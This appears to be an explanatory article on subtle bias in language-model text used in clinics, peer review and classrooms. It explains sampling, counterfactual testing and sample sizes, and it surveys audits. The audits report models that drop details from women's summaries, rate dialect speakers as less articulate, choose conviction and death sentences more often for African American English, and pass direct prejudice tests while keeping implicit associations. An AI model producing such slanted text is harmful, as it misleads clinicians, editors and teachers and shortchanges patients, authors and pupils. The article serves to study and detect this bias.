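# Subtle bias in machine-generated text: clinical notes, research writing and teaching

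## Generated text in clinics, research and schools

Subtle bias in machine-generated text is a systematic difference or slant that the facts of the case, or of the source, do not justify. It can occur even when each sentence is accurate. The text comes from language models, programs that write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word fragment, given the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. Doctors use these programs to draft visit notes and condense long records, researchers use them to summarise papers and write peer reviews, and teachers use them to make worksheets and comment on essays. In each setting, someone who had no part in producing the text, such as a specialist, an editor or a student, may read it and act on it.

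### How a language model writes

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more, and turns the scores into probabilities. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process. A one-page note takes several hundred repetitions. The scores come from training. Developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that came next in a vast collection of writing, then adjust them further so that its answers suit the people who rate them.

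Suppose a draft note has got as far as "The patient", and the model gives "reports" a probability of 60%, "describes" 30% and "complains" 10%. Most drafts will continue with "reports", and about one in ten with "complains". A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the favourite. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

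At T = 1, the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5, "reports" rises to 78% and "complains" falls to 2%. At T = 2, they are 47% and 19%. As T approaches zero, the program picks the most likely token almost every time.

Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a small difference early on can change the rest of the text. If two runs of the same prompt had a 99% chance of agreeing at each of 200 steps, they would produce identical texts only about 13% of the time. Even at a temperature of zero, runs can differ because servers process many requests together, and tiny rounding differences can reverse a near-tie between two tokens.

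The variation affects judgements as well as phrasing. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, ten times each. Even the most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave the same score in all ten runs for only 56.5% of the papers.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts writing. The user may have typed only a small part of it. In a commercial tool, the prompt typically also includes the vendor's standing instructions ("write a note under these headings"), a template, and the source material, such as a transcript, manuscript or essay. Any detail in that material can change the probabilities of the words the model writes next, whether or not the detail is relevant to the task.

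### From a visit to a signed note

A 58-year-old man sees his family doctor because his chest feels tight on the stairs. The doctor uses an AI scribe, a tool that records a clinical visit, transcribes it and drafts the note for a clinician to edit and sign. *Beyond Time Saved* (Ekstrom, 2026), a critique of how hospitals evaluate these tools, lists their parts. Speech recognition turns the sound into words, a second step works out who spoke them, and a language model condenses the result. An error at any stage carries forward. If the software attributes the wife's remark about her own palpitations to the patient, the model will write a fluent clinical note that gives him a symptom he does not have.

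The doctor is the first to read the draft and decides what to keep, correct or add. The draft reduces ten minutes of talk about the stairs, the patient's job and his father's heart attack to perhaps 200 words, and nothing on the screen reminds the doctor of what the model left out. Once signed, the note becomes the doctor's own statement, regardless of how many errors or omissions the doctor caught.

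After that, the note goes to people who were not in the room. A cardiologist reads it to decide how soon to see the man and which test to order. A hospital team relies on it when taking over his care. A coder translates it into billing codes, which determine what the insurer pays, and if treatment goes wrong, lawyers will read it as the record of what he told his doctor. Months later, another model may condense this note and forty others into a summary. A new clinician, or a social worker deciding how many hours of home help he needs, may read that summary without ever opening the original note.

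Clinics have adopted these tools quickly, largely because of paperwork. Physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour of direct care, according to an estimate Ekstrom cites. By June 2025, 1,744 of the 2,784 US hospitals on the Epic record system (62.6%) had adopted an AI documentation tool, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). That count includes every hospital in a health system that had installed, or was still installing, at least one such tool, so some of the 1,744 may have had it in only a few departments or not yet at all. After adjustment for size, region, workload and finances, the adoption rate was 70.2% among nonprofit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones.

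Clinicians who have an AI scribe may not use it for most visits. *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a 2026 announcement from Mass General Brigham, describes a study that followed more than 1,800 clinicians with scribes at five US institutions. Only 32% of them used the tool in more than half of their visits.

Doctors' own answers suggest a similar middle position. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 1,342 physicians answered a question about which AI applications they use in practice. Of these, 28% used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes, 28% for chart summaries, and 30% for discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. The Association's headline figure of 81% combines the 72% who used at least one of 17 listed applications with the 9% who were unsure which ones their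 practice offered.

### Papers, summaries and peer reviews

The most common use in that same survey was summarizing medical research and standards of care. About 39% of the physicians used AI for this, up from 13% in 2024. A doctor deciding whether a new blood thinner suits a frail patient can read a four-sentence summary of a trial and prescribe based on it. Unless the summary includes them, the doctor won't see details such as whom the trial enrolled and how uncertain the result was. Researchers also rely on summaries to decide which papers to read in full and which to cite.

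More people read a peer review. At the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where publication counts for about as much as in a good journal, several reviewers read each submission, write comments and give it a score. An area chair reads the reviews, runs the discussion and recommends acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs go over the borderline cases, and the programme chairs make the final decisions. The paper's authors also read the reviews and revise the paper in response. ICML accepted 26.6% of 24,661 submissions in 2026, so a lukewarm paragraph in a review can affect the decision, and careers and funding depend on the outcome.

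The best evidence of how much of this text models now write comes from a randomised experiment at that conference, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). Some reviewers were banned from using language models. Others could use a model to understand the paper and polish their own prose, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban reported using a model anyway. Among those allowed limited use, 91.5% reported some use, and 36.5% admitted at least one forbidden use. Polishing was the most common task, followed by understanding the paper.

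These answers come from the 1,486 people, area chairs included, who chose to reply, and those who broke a rule had reason to keep quiet. The text of the reviews suggests heavier use. Kim and colleagues ran the reviews through Pangram's detector, which classed only 52.2% of those written under the ban as human-written, against 37.0% under the permissive policy. Part of the gap between reported and detected use may reflect permitted use, since the ban exempted spelling and grammar checkers, some of which now contain language models. Detectors also tend to misclassify polished prose. In an evaluation of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, which Kim and colleagues cite, human reviews that a model had only tidied up were often classed as machine-written. The true rate of use under the ban probably lies between the reported and detected rates.

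The choice of policy had little effect on the results. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, and average scores differed by 0.01 points. However, model use was common under both policies, and the comparison averages over all kinds of papers.

Evidence on peer review is patchier. In an analysis published in 2025, Pangram classed around 21% of the peer reviews at ICLR, a large AI conference, as fully machine-generated. *Nature* reported a survey of 1,600 academics in which more than half had used AI tools while reviewing manuscripts. Some venues now use AI reviews openly. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, another large AI conference, added one labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review. In King and Worthington's own experiments, AI reviews beat those of well-paid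 human experts on every measure they could construct, which gives editors a reason to go further than AAAI-26 did.

### Essays, worksheets and school reports

A fourteen-year-old pupil hands in an essay on *Macbeth*. Her teacher pastes it into a chatbot with the marking criteria and asks for comments, and the model returns three paragraphs and perhaps a suggested mark. The teacher reads them and decides whether to pass them on unchanged, which is tempting with thirty essays to mark. The pupil then reads them and decides what to fix and, less visibly, whether she is any good at this. If the mark stands, it counts towards a term grade, which other teachers and her parents will read when the school decides which class she joins next year.

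Teaching materials differ because they influence a whole class rather than a decision about one pupil. The teacher checks a draft worksheet for mistakes and level, and then thirty children read it. Who does which job in the word problems and whose history the reading passage covers can shape what those children take to be normal.

Teachers' use of AI is widespread and seems to have stopped growing, at least in the United States. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026), a Gallup report, found that 59% of primary and secondary educators used AI in the last school year. *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next* (Langreo, 2026) reports that use held steady over the past year. In England, only 12% of teachers had never used AI for schoolwork by late 2025, according to *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser), which draws on daily polls with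 roughly 8,000 to 10,000 respondents. Among the teachers who had used it, 54% did so for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes, 41% for letters to parents and 39% for school reports. These figures can include very light use, since only 14% had planned any part of their most recent lesson with AI.

Teachers use AI more often to make materials than to comment on pupils' work. In a survey by the teaching marketplace TPT, 44% of respondents created instructional resources with AI and 4% graded with it (THE Journal, *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom*, 2026). Because TPT sells teaching resources, its sample of 11,500 people in schools around the world may lean towards teachers who like ready-made materials. Still, American Institutes for Research's *Teaching With AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a snapshot of one US district, where 94% of educators used AI, more for lesson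 planning than for grading, feedback and analysing student work.

Teachers who use AI for feedback mostly make up their own rules. Ash and Senseman surveyed 2,069 US public school teachers in February and March 2026 for *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* and found that 58% had no guidance on AI for grading and student feedback. Among teachers who did have guidance on grading, 36% described it as encouraging AI use, 10% as discouraging it, and the rest as neither.

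### Bias, cues and counterfactual pairs

A difference between generated texts counts as bias only if it is systematic and the facts don't justify it. To be systematic, it must recur across many texts, because the wording of a single draft may be due to chance. Some differences are justified, such as raising possible pregnancy in a note about a 30-year-old woman with stomach pain but not in one about a 30-year-old man with the same symptom. Other cases are harder and may require a clinician to judge whether a patient's sex or age is relevant to a particular symptom.

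A cue is anything in the input that signals a person's group or status. It may be a stated label such as "Black male", or it may be a name, a pronoun, a dialect or an affiliation. Cues can be included unintentionally. A transcript preserves the patient's way of speaking, a manuscript lists the author's university under the title, and a pupil's essay has her name at the top.

To find out whether a cue changes the output, researchers build a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for that one cue:

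> Mrs Davies, 84, lives alone and needs help to wash and dress.  
> Mr Davies, 84, lives alone and needs help to wash and dress.

The researcher gives both lines to the same model with the same instruction, such as to summarise the person's care needs, and compares the results. If the summaries mention washing for Mr Davies but tend to omit it for Mrs Davies, their needs cannot explain the difference, because they are the same. One run of each would prove little because a model's text varies so much by chance, so a proper test uses many pairs and usually several runs of each. A formal counterpart of this idea is counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair if it would have stayed the same had the person belonged to another group. Real records are harder to alter than the example. Turning Mrs Davies into Mr Davies across forty pages means changing every pronoun, and if she once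 had a hysterectomy, the researcher has to remove any mention of it from both versions or leave her out of the test.

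## Bias that no single text shows

Subtle bias is an unjustified difference or slant in a pattern across many texts, each of which would pass as accurate and acceptable on its own. For example, a summary that omits Mrs Davies's trouble with washing may still be good, because every summary omits something and a busy colleague might have left out the same detail. But if the model omits trouble with washing more often for women than for men with the same needs, its summaries are biased as a set, even if none contains a false sentence.

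Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, make a similar distinction for harmful output in general. An "instance harm", such as a slur, occurs in a single output, while a "distributional harm" appears only across many outputs. There is nothing wrong with the sentence "he was a doctor", but a model may still do harm if it makes doctors male more often than any other gender when the context leaves gender open.

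A single output is only one of many the model could have produced (*Exposing the Unsaid*, 2026), so one text is poor evidence of a bias in the model's probabilities.

### Faults that look similar

A clinical note that lists a blood thinner the patient has never taken is wrong whoever the patient is, and checking the medication list will reveal the error. A model could also invent more facts for one group than for another, but each affected text would still contain an error that a careful reader might catch.

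Readers can also recognise an open stereotype without comparing texts. One example is "Women are terrible at math", which Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) discuss in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*. They class "Sally is terrible at math" as a remark on an individual, whereas FairPrism, an earlier dataset of labelled examples, treats it as a milder stereotype. Counting such remarks would help more than arguing over how to class one. A model that writes them more often about girls than about boys with the same marks is biased, even though each school report reads as a comment on one child.

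Subtle bias can arise without anyone choosing it, but some slant is deliberate. A drug company could instruct a model to play down its product's side effects, and the text might look just like text with an accidental slant. When the slant is deliberate, an investigator can look for the instruction.

Random variation is the easiest to confuse with bias, because either could cause a single omission. Across many summaries, chance omissions even out between men and women, but a gap caused by bias remains.

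### Comparing cases and checking the source

Some bias shows only when someone compares cases. A reader who checks Mrs Davies's summary against her full record can see that it leaves out the washing, but not that the model would have kept it for Mr Davies. To find that out, the reader also needs his summary, or a large number of summaries for men and women like them.

Readers can detect other bias by checking a single text against its source. If a trial found that a drug helped some adults under 60 and the summary states that it helps adults, a reader can find the slant by comparing that one summary with the paper. An edited text can likewise be compared with the original. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports an experiment in which models edited posts that people had written for or against various positions, with the aim of improving them. The models shifted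 the stance of the posts on average, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. The shifts correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly.

Even there, the evidence of bias is an average over many posts. One rewrite may soften a complaint by chance, and the next may sharpen one. Comparing a text with its source can show that the text is slanted, but only many such comparisons can show that the model is biased.

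### Why a reader might miss it

The case for thinking that readers will miss subtle bias is short:

1. The reader sees one version of the text.
2. That version is accurate and within normal professional variation.
3. The bias is a difference between versions.
4. So the reader cannot see the bias.

Each premise is roughly true, but has exceptions that matter in practice.

Bias is hard to detect when the reader sees only one version of a text, and the same problem arises in ordinary discrimination. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a civil servant who is unfriendly to an immigrant. A witness may not know how the official treats everyone else. Similarly, a cardiologist reading a woman's referral letter never sees the letter the model would have written had the patient been a man. Teachers and editors do read many generated texts side by side,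 but thirty essays differ in far more than the names at the top, so the comments on one pupil's essay may be cooler because the essay is weaker.

The clinician who conducted the visit is better placed than the cardiologist to catch the omission, because she heard the patient. She can notice that the draft lacks the chest tightness and put it back, which protects that patient. But she has no second version to compare with the draft, so she may never learn that the model drops the symptom more often for women. If clinicians reliably made such repairs, the bias would never reach the signed record, but experiments on human checkers give reason to doubt that they do.

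Normal variation is most plausible as an explanation for omissions. *For the record*, a review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that deciding what a clinical record can safely leave out takes judgement. Two good doctors will decide differently. Omissions are also common. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six tools for primary care and found at least one omission with each. A reader who notices a gap can therefore attribute it to normal variation. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* raises the concern, without measuring it, that AI errors may be more uniform across visits than clinicians' own errors and less noticeable.

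The premise is weaker for wording. Doctors use "poor historian" to describe a patient who gives an unclear account. The phrase is plainly judgemental, and a reader can object to it in a single note, but she can't tell from that note whether the model uses it more for some patients than for others. Some omissions also fall outside normal variation. No competent colleague would accept a summary that left out a severe drug allergy, whatever the patient's sex.

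Bias is usually a difference between versions of a text, but a slant away from a source is the clear exception. A doctor who compares a summary with the trial report can see that "adults under 60" has become "adults". Few will make that comparison, because people mostly ask for a summary to avoid reading the report.

A reader who has only the text may suspect a comparative bias, and she may be right, but she cannot establish it. Her suspicion also depends on her expectations. In the studies by Jakob and colleagues, people looked through a company's pay decisions and flagged those that might be biased. Their ideas about who typically suffers or benefits from gender discrimination affected how ready they were to see it.

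More data helps people detect discrimination only up to a point. *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination* describes an experiment with the salaries and qualifications of women and men in ten departments of an imaginary company. People easily noticed when the better-qualified sex earned less. They had more trouble when that sex earned at least as much but was still underpaid for its qualifications. Similarly, Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people judging discrimination overlook information that they could infer but that isn't stated. The unwritten version of a referral letter is even harder to take into account, because the reader can't infer what it would have contained.

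### How many notes it takes

Suppose a model summarises the records of people who all need help with washing, and it omits that need from 12% of the men's summaries and 18% of the women's. A woman's summary is then 1.5 times as likely as a man's to omit the need, yet more than four in five summaries for each sex include it. These figures are invented, but researchers have looked for gaps of this kind in real care records.

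To find out how many notes would reveal the gap, a researcher first chooses two error rates. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when no difference exists. A power of 80% means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, gives the usual formula for the number of notes in each group:

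n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + p_2(1 − p_2)] / (p_1 − p_2)²

The two omission rates are p_1 and p_2. The values z_a = 1.96 and z_b = 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. The terms in square brackets measure how much the omissions vary by chance. With the example's figures,

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.1056 + 0.1476) / 0.0036 ≈ 552

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) gives 555. With either formula, the researcher needs about 550 notes per group, or 1,100 in all. Smaller differences require far more notes, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. If the rates were 12% and 15%, the researcher would need about 2,030 notes per group.

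A clinician who reads 30 of these notes for men and 30 for women will encounter, on average, a total of 3.6 omissions in the men's notes and 5.4 in the women's. Even if she catches every one, there is about a one-in-three chance that she will find at least as many in the men's notes as in the women's. A statistical test on the 60 notes would detect the gap only about one time in ten.

Seeing more patients would help her only slowly. If one visit in ten involves a patient with this need, she must see 11,000 patients to collect 1,100 relevant notes. At 20 patients a day, that takes 550 working days, and the vendor may well have replaced the model by then. She would also have to check each note against the visit and keep a tally by sex. Fifty clinicians pooling their notes could collect the same number in eleven days.

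The calculation also assumes that the men and women are otherwise comparable. In a real clinic, the women may be older or have longer records, and either difference could affect what the model omits. Counterfactual pairs remove that problem by using the same record twice. A small study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the model is fair because, as Gan stresses, the sample may simply have been too small.

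### When the difference is justified

A gap that remains after all this counting may still be appropriate, but many tests of language models don't allow for this. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 sets of test questions about fairness and found that 32 were based on treating every group alike. Treating groups alike can produce errors, such as the answer that the US compulsory draft applies equally to men and women. The paper separates questions of fact, such as who is subject to the draft, from questions of value, such as whether an employer should make extra efforts to recruit an under-represented group. An unequal output may need a factual justification, a value-based one, or both.

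A model might advise a pregnancy test before a CT scan for women and never for men. Biology can justify this difference if the advice depends on whether the patient could be pregnant, but the sex on the record is only a rough guide to that. A model that recommends the test to a 75-year-old woman, or omits it for a transgender man who could be pregnant, is relying on recorded sex.

Grammar comments are harder to judge. Suppose a model makes six of them on an English learner's essay and two on a classmate's, although the essays contain the same number of errors. A teaching aim might justify the difference if the teacher had asked for extra language practice for this pupil and had evidence that such comments help. That would also involve a value judgement, because a pupil can attend to only so many comments, and four more on grammar may leave her with less attention for comments on her argument.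 Without such an aim, the model has responded to the label "English learner" rather than to anything in the essay.

A reviewing model might also place more trust in a laboratory with a strong record. If other groups have repeatedly reproduced the laboratory's results, that is evidence about things a manuscript can't fully show, such as how carefully the staff ran the experiments. It doesn't excuse a statistical mistake in the manuscript. The university's fame is a much weaker guide than the laboratory's own results. The journal may want reviewers to ignore even a good record and judge only the work, so that newcomers get a fair hearing. Until the journal decides this, no one can say whether the extra trust is a bias.

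Models can also err by treating people alike when they shouldn't. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, argue that models often default to equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, on four sets of value questions. One method had the model decide whether the situation called for different treatment before answering. This method beat four other ways of prompting in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set, although correcting the model's first decision did not always improve its final answer.

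A counterfactual test that rewards identical outputs would miss this failure, because a model that never mentions pregnancy to anyone would get a perfect score. Researchers therefore need to decide which differences the facts or the task would justify before they count the gaps. Rauh and colleagues allow for such differences in their standard, which says that performance across groups should be "equal, or justifiably different".

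### Three kinds of harm

An unjustified difference can hurt people through the decisions others make, through how it portrays them, or by giving them a worse product. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 172 articles and frameworks, calls these allocative, representational and quality-of-service harms.

Text causes harm through decisions only when someone acts on it. If a social worker reads that Mrs Davies lives alone, but not that she needs help to wash, she may approve fewer hours of home care. But the social worker might also phone Mrs Davies or open the full record, so the gap in care can't be measured from the summaries alone. When Rauh and colleagues examined existing tests of harmful text in 2022, they found none that directly measured an unequal distribution of resources or opportunities.

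A portrayal can do harm even when no one bases a decision on it. A set of reading passages in which every engineer is a man gives pupils a false picture of engineering, even if no school uses the passages to choose who studies physics. People can also be harmed by how a text depicts their group without reading it. A group's absence is especially hard to notice because there is no offending sentence to find. Corvi and colleagues observe that erasure, the failure to acknowledge a group or its differences, often involves a lack of representation.

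Unequal quality means the tool works less well for some people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes worse performance for speakers of non-standard dialects in tasks including translation and question answering. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a comparison of an AI scribe with human scribes across 710 emergency visits. The AI scribe's notes were similar in quality to the human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. That gap might have an ordinary cause, such as a parent and child talking over each other, but the child's next doctor still gets a worse note.

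One fault can do more than one kind of harm. If speech recognition garbles a patient's dialect, the draft may omit a symptom, and a specialist may then put the patient further down the waiting list. Research on clinical models has rarely traced a fault through all of these steps. Suenghataiphorn, Tribuddharat and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Large Language Models Across Clinical Applications*, reviewed 38 studies from searches up to January 2025. They found examples of all three kinds of harm, though some studies reported no significant bias. None of the 38 studies directly assessed bias that arose after a model went into use.

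## How a language model comes to write biased text

A language model learns associations between groups and traits from the human writing it is trained on. A cue in the prompt, such as a name, can then lead the model to apply those associations to one patient or pupil. When space is short, they can affect which facts the model includes. A model can also copy a slant from its source. Later training makes openly prejudiced answers rarer but leaves many indirect associations in place.

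Experiments show that cues change what models write, and that a model can pass direct tests for prejudice but fail indirect ones. Few companies publish the text their models learned from, so researchers mostly have to infer where the associations come from and how they affect the choice of facts.

### Associations learned from human writing

A model picks up any pattern that helps it predict the next word, including social patterns. In ordinary English, words for women appear near words about nursing more often than words for men do, as Hauser and Schwarz (2022) note in *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*. A model trained on such text tends to give "she" a higher probability than "he" after "The nurse said that", although nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's sex. Models may similarly favour much-cited papers because those papers appear more often in training text.

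The association a model learns can be stronger than the real pattern. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common among Black Americans than white Americans. But when researchers asked GPT-4 to describe a case, it described the patient as Black 97% of the time, far above the true share (study cited in Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*).

To test whether a model inherited an association from its training text, researchers need to compare the two. They can do this with ClinicalBERT, a 2019 model whose developers further trained a general-purpose model, BERT, on notes from one Boston hospital. ClinicalBERT is an older kind of model that fills in a blank using the words on both sides and does not write text from left to right.

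Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, inserted descriptions such as "Black female" into 98 sentences from hospital notes. Soetan then compared the probabilities ClinicalBERT gave to words such as "refused" and "agitated" with those it gave for a white man. Of the 32 significant differences, 21 went in the opposite direction to the word frequencies in the notes. For example, "refused" appeared about twice as often in Black patients' notes as in white patients' (15.4 against 7.8 times per 10,000 words), yet the model gave it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man.

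Soetan's evidence is too weak to support the conclusion that the model generated most of the bias itself. Counts of single words ignore context, and BERT had already learned from general text before it was trained on any hospital notes. The counts also seem to be very small. Every published rate for Asian patients is a multiple of 1 in 2,100, which suggests a sample of about 2,100 words. The word "agitated" never appeared in that sample, but a single occurrence would have given Asian patients the highest rate of any group and turned one of the 21 contradictions into a match. The audit is better evidence that race and sex affect the model's probabilities than of where the effect comes from.

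### How a cue brings an association into play

A stated demographic label is the most direct cue for biased text. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews earlier audits, including one in which adding a demographic description to medical exam questions changed 20.3% of answers across six models.

The effects of sex and race labels can also interact. Lee and colleagues made 12 versions of each of a set of real emergency records, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, for a total of 2,280 cases. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated how urgently each patient needed care. The ratings differed by sex, and the gap was larger in some racial groups than in others. A test that swapped "male" and "female" only for white patients could therefore underestimate the bias.

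A name or pronoun can have the same effect, as in "Julia has had chest pain since Monday", and so can a way of speaking. Straattaal is a Dutch street language that draws on several immigrant languages. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports how strongly models linked it with names typical of people with a migration background, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (the maximum). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87 and the smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.48. Part of that link is accurate, and it doesn't show that the models produce worse judgements of the speakers.

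### What a short summary keeps

A summary of forty pages has to leave out nearly everything, so a slight bias can determine whether a fact is included. Suppose a summary of Mrs Davies's record has room for one more clause, and the model is equally likely to write "needs help to wash" or "enjoys seeing her family". If an association between women and family life raises the score of the family clause by 0.4, the probability of that clause rises from 50% to 60% at a temperature of 1, and to 88% at 0.2. Near zero, the summary almost always omits her need for help with washing. A low temperature makes a clinical tool more consistent, but it can also turn a slight bias into a near-constant omission.

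This example is an inference from how models generate text. Comparing summaries of paired records can show that a cue affected the selection, but it can't show which association was responsible.

### Copying a slant from the source

Some bias is already in the input. Suppose a nurse writes "refused physiotherapy" about a woman who had asked to postpone it because she was in pain. The model is then more likely to use "refused" in its summary, and the next reader would think she had turned down treatment. Bias can also enter earlier, for example when speech recognition or an interpreter garbles what the patient said.

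Wording in the input can affect a model's advice as well as its prose. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites an emergency triage audit in which more stigmatising language led models to recommend less aggressive care.

If staff write "refused" more often about one group of patients, a model can pass on that difference by copying their notes accurately, without responding to the patient's group. A counterfactual pair that changes only the patient's sex would miss this problem, because both versions would contain "refused".

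### Less open prejudice, but lasting dialect bias

Later training on human ratings penalises openly racist replies, so they become rarer. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentence openings such as "We are". Nearly all the models without this training favoured the in-group and disparaged outsiders, compared with only some of the models that had it.

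Raters rarely see how a model would have responded to the same message in another dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for dialect bias in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear speech in two dialects and judge the speakers. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation began "I am so happy".

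The researchers put each tweet into a prompt such as "a person who says this tends to be" and measured the probability of words such as "lazy" and "intelligent". No prompt mentioned race. For matched pairs, a simple measure of the association between a word x and the dialect is

association(x) = average of log [P(x after the African American English tweet) / P(x after the standard tweet)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.03% after one tweet and 0.02% after its translation, that pair contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41. A positive average means the model links the word more strongly with African American English.

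Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' associations with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in comparable surveys of people since 1933. These associations also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases with African American English and 62.1% with standard English. For defendants guilty of first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. Tests with Appalachian English and with deliberately garbled text indicated that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

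Direct questions about African Americans produced much more favourable adjectives than the dialect did, especially after training on human ratings. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the leading adjectives rose from 0.22 in GPT-3, which lacked that training, to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which had it. The average for adjectives linked indirectly with the dialect barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. The two models may have differed in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. Hofmann and colleagues attribute the remaining prejudice to text from the web, but they did not test this.

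Developers have since replaced all five models, but newer models show the bias too. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used the same pairs of tweets to test Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4. The models rated each tweet from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. All three rated standard English as moderately more articulate, while ratings of determination hardly differed. When the models saw both tweets at once, the gaps widened, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. A teacher who pastes a whole class's essays into one prompt may lead the model to compare them in a similar way.

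Naming the dialect generally widened the gaps when the tweets appeared side by side, but narrowed them for Llama and DeepSeek when each tweet appeared alone. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) also reports more bias when a prompt named the dialect than when it only contained dialect text. These results may conflict less with the *Nature* study than they seem to, because Hofmann and colleagues' direct questions named a racial group. Training may have taught models to avoid bias when a prompt says "African American" but not when it names a dialect.

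### Passing the direct tests

Psychologists distinguish explicit bias, which people express when asked about a group, from implicit bias, which shows up in indirect tasks. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this distinction to models in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. For 98% of the questions that invited a stereotype on one standard test, GPT-4 correctly answered that it did not have enough information.

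The researchers then gave models a list of words and asked them to write one of two group terms after each. In one example, GPT-4 wrote "girl" after five of seven humanities words and "boy" after five of seven science words. The score is

bias = (humanities words among those given "girl") + (science words among those given "boy") − 1

where each term in brackets is a proportion. Here it is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. An even split gives 0, and a perfectly stereotyped list gives 1. Across eight models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2, Bai and colleagues found bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. A later medical version of the test, reported in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, produced an average of 0.38, with the highest scores for race.

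The associations in word lists matter only if they affect something else, so Bai and colleagues also asked the models to make decisions, such as assigning Julia and Ben to lead workshops on weddings and management. GPT-4 tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. For each one-point rise in its word score, the odds of a discriminatory decision were about 2.7 times as high. However, GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its word list could have influenced the decision that followed. It also showed less bias when it judged one person at a time.

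Some newer models do much better when they write out intermediate steps before answering. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word test on 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the earlier study. Their average scores were:

| Model | Without written reasoning | With written reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
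| GPT-4.1 (without), o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning had no such effect on associations unrelated to social groups, such as the link between "cause" and unpleasant words. This suggests that GPT and Claude apply a learned rule against stereotyping but still have the underlying associations. Apsel and Jones caution that the lower scores may be specific to this task, and a clinical summary contains fewer hints that stereotypes are at issue.

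In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found that in ambiguous contexts, models further trained to follow human values represented race less in their early internal processing than models without that training. They infer that the safeguards then fail to engage. This would explain why a model can answer direct questions about race well and still do badly on indirect tasks, but not why naming a dialect can make its judgements worse.

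### Declining to guess a patient's sex

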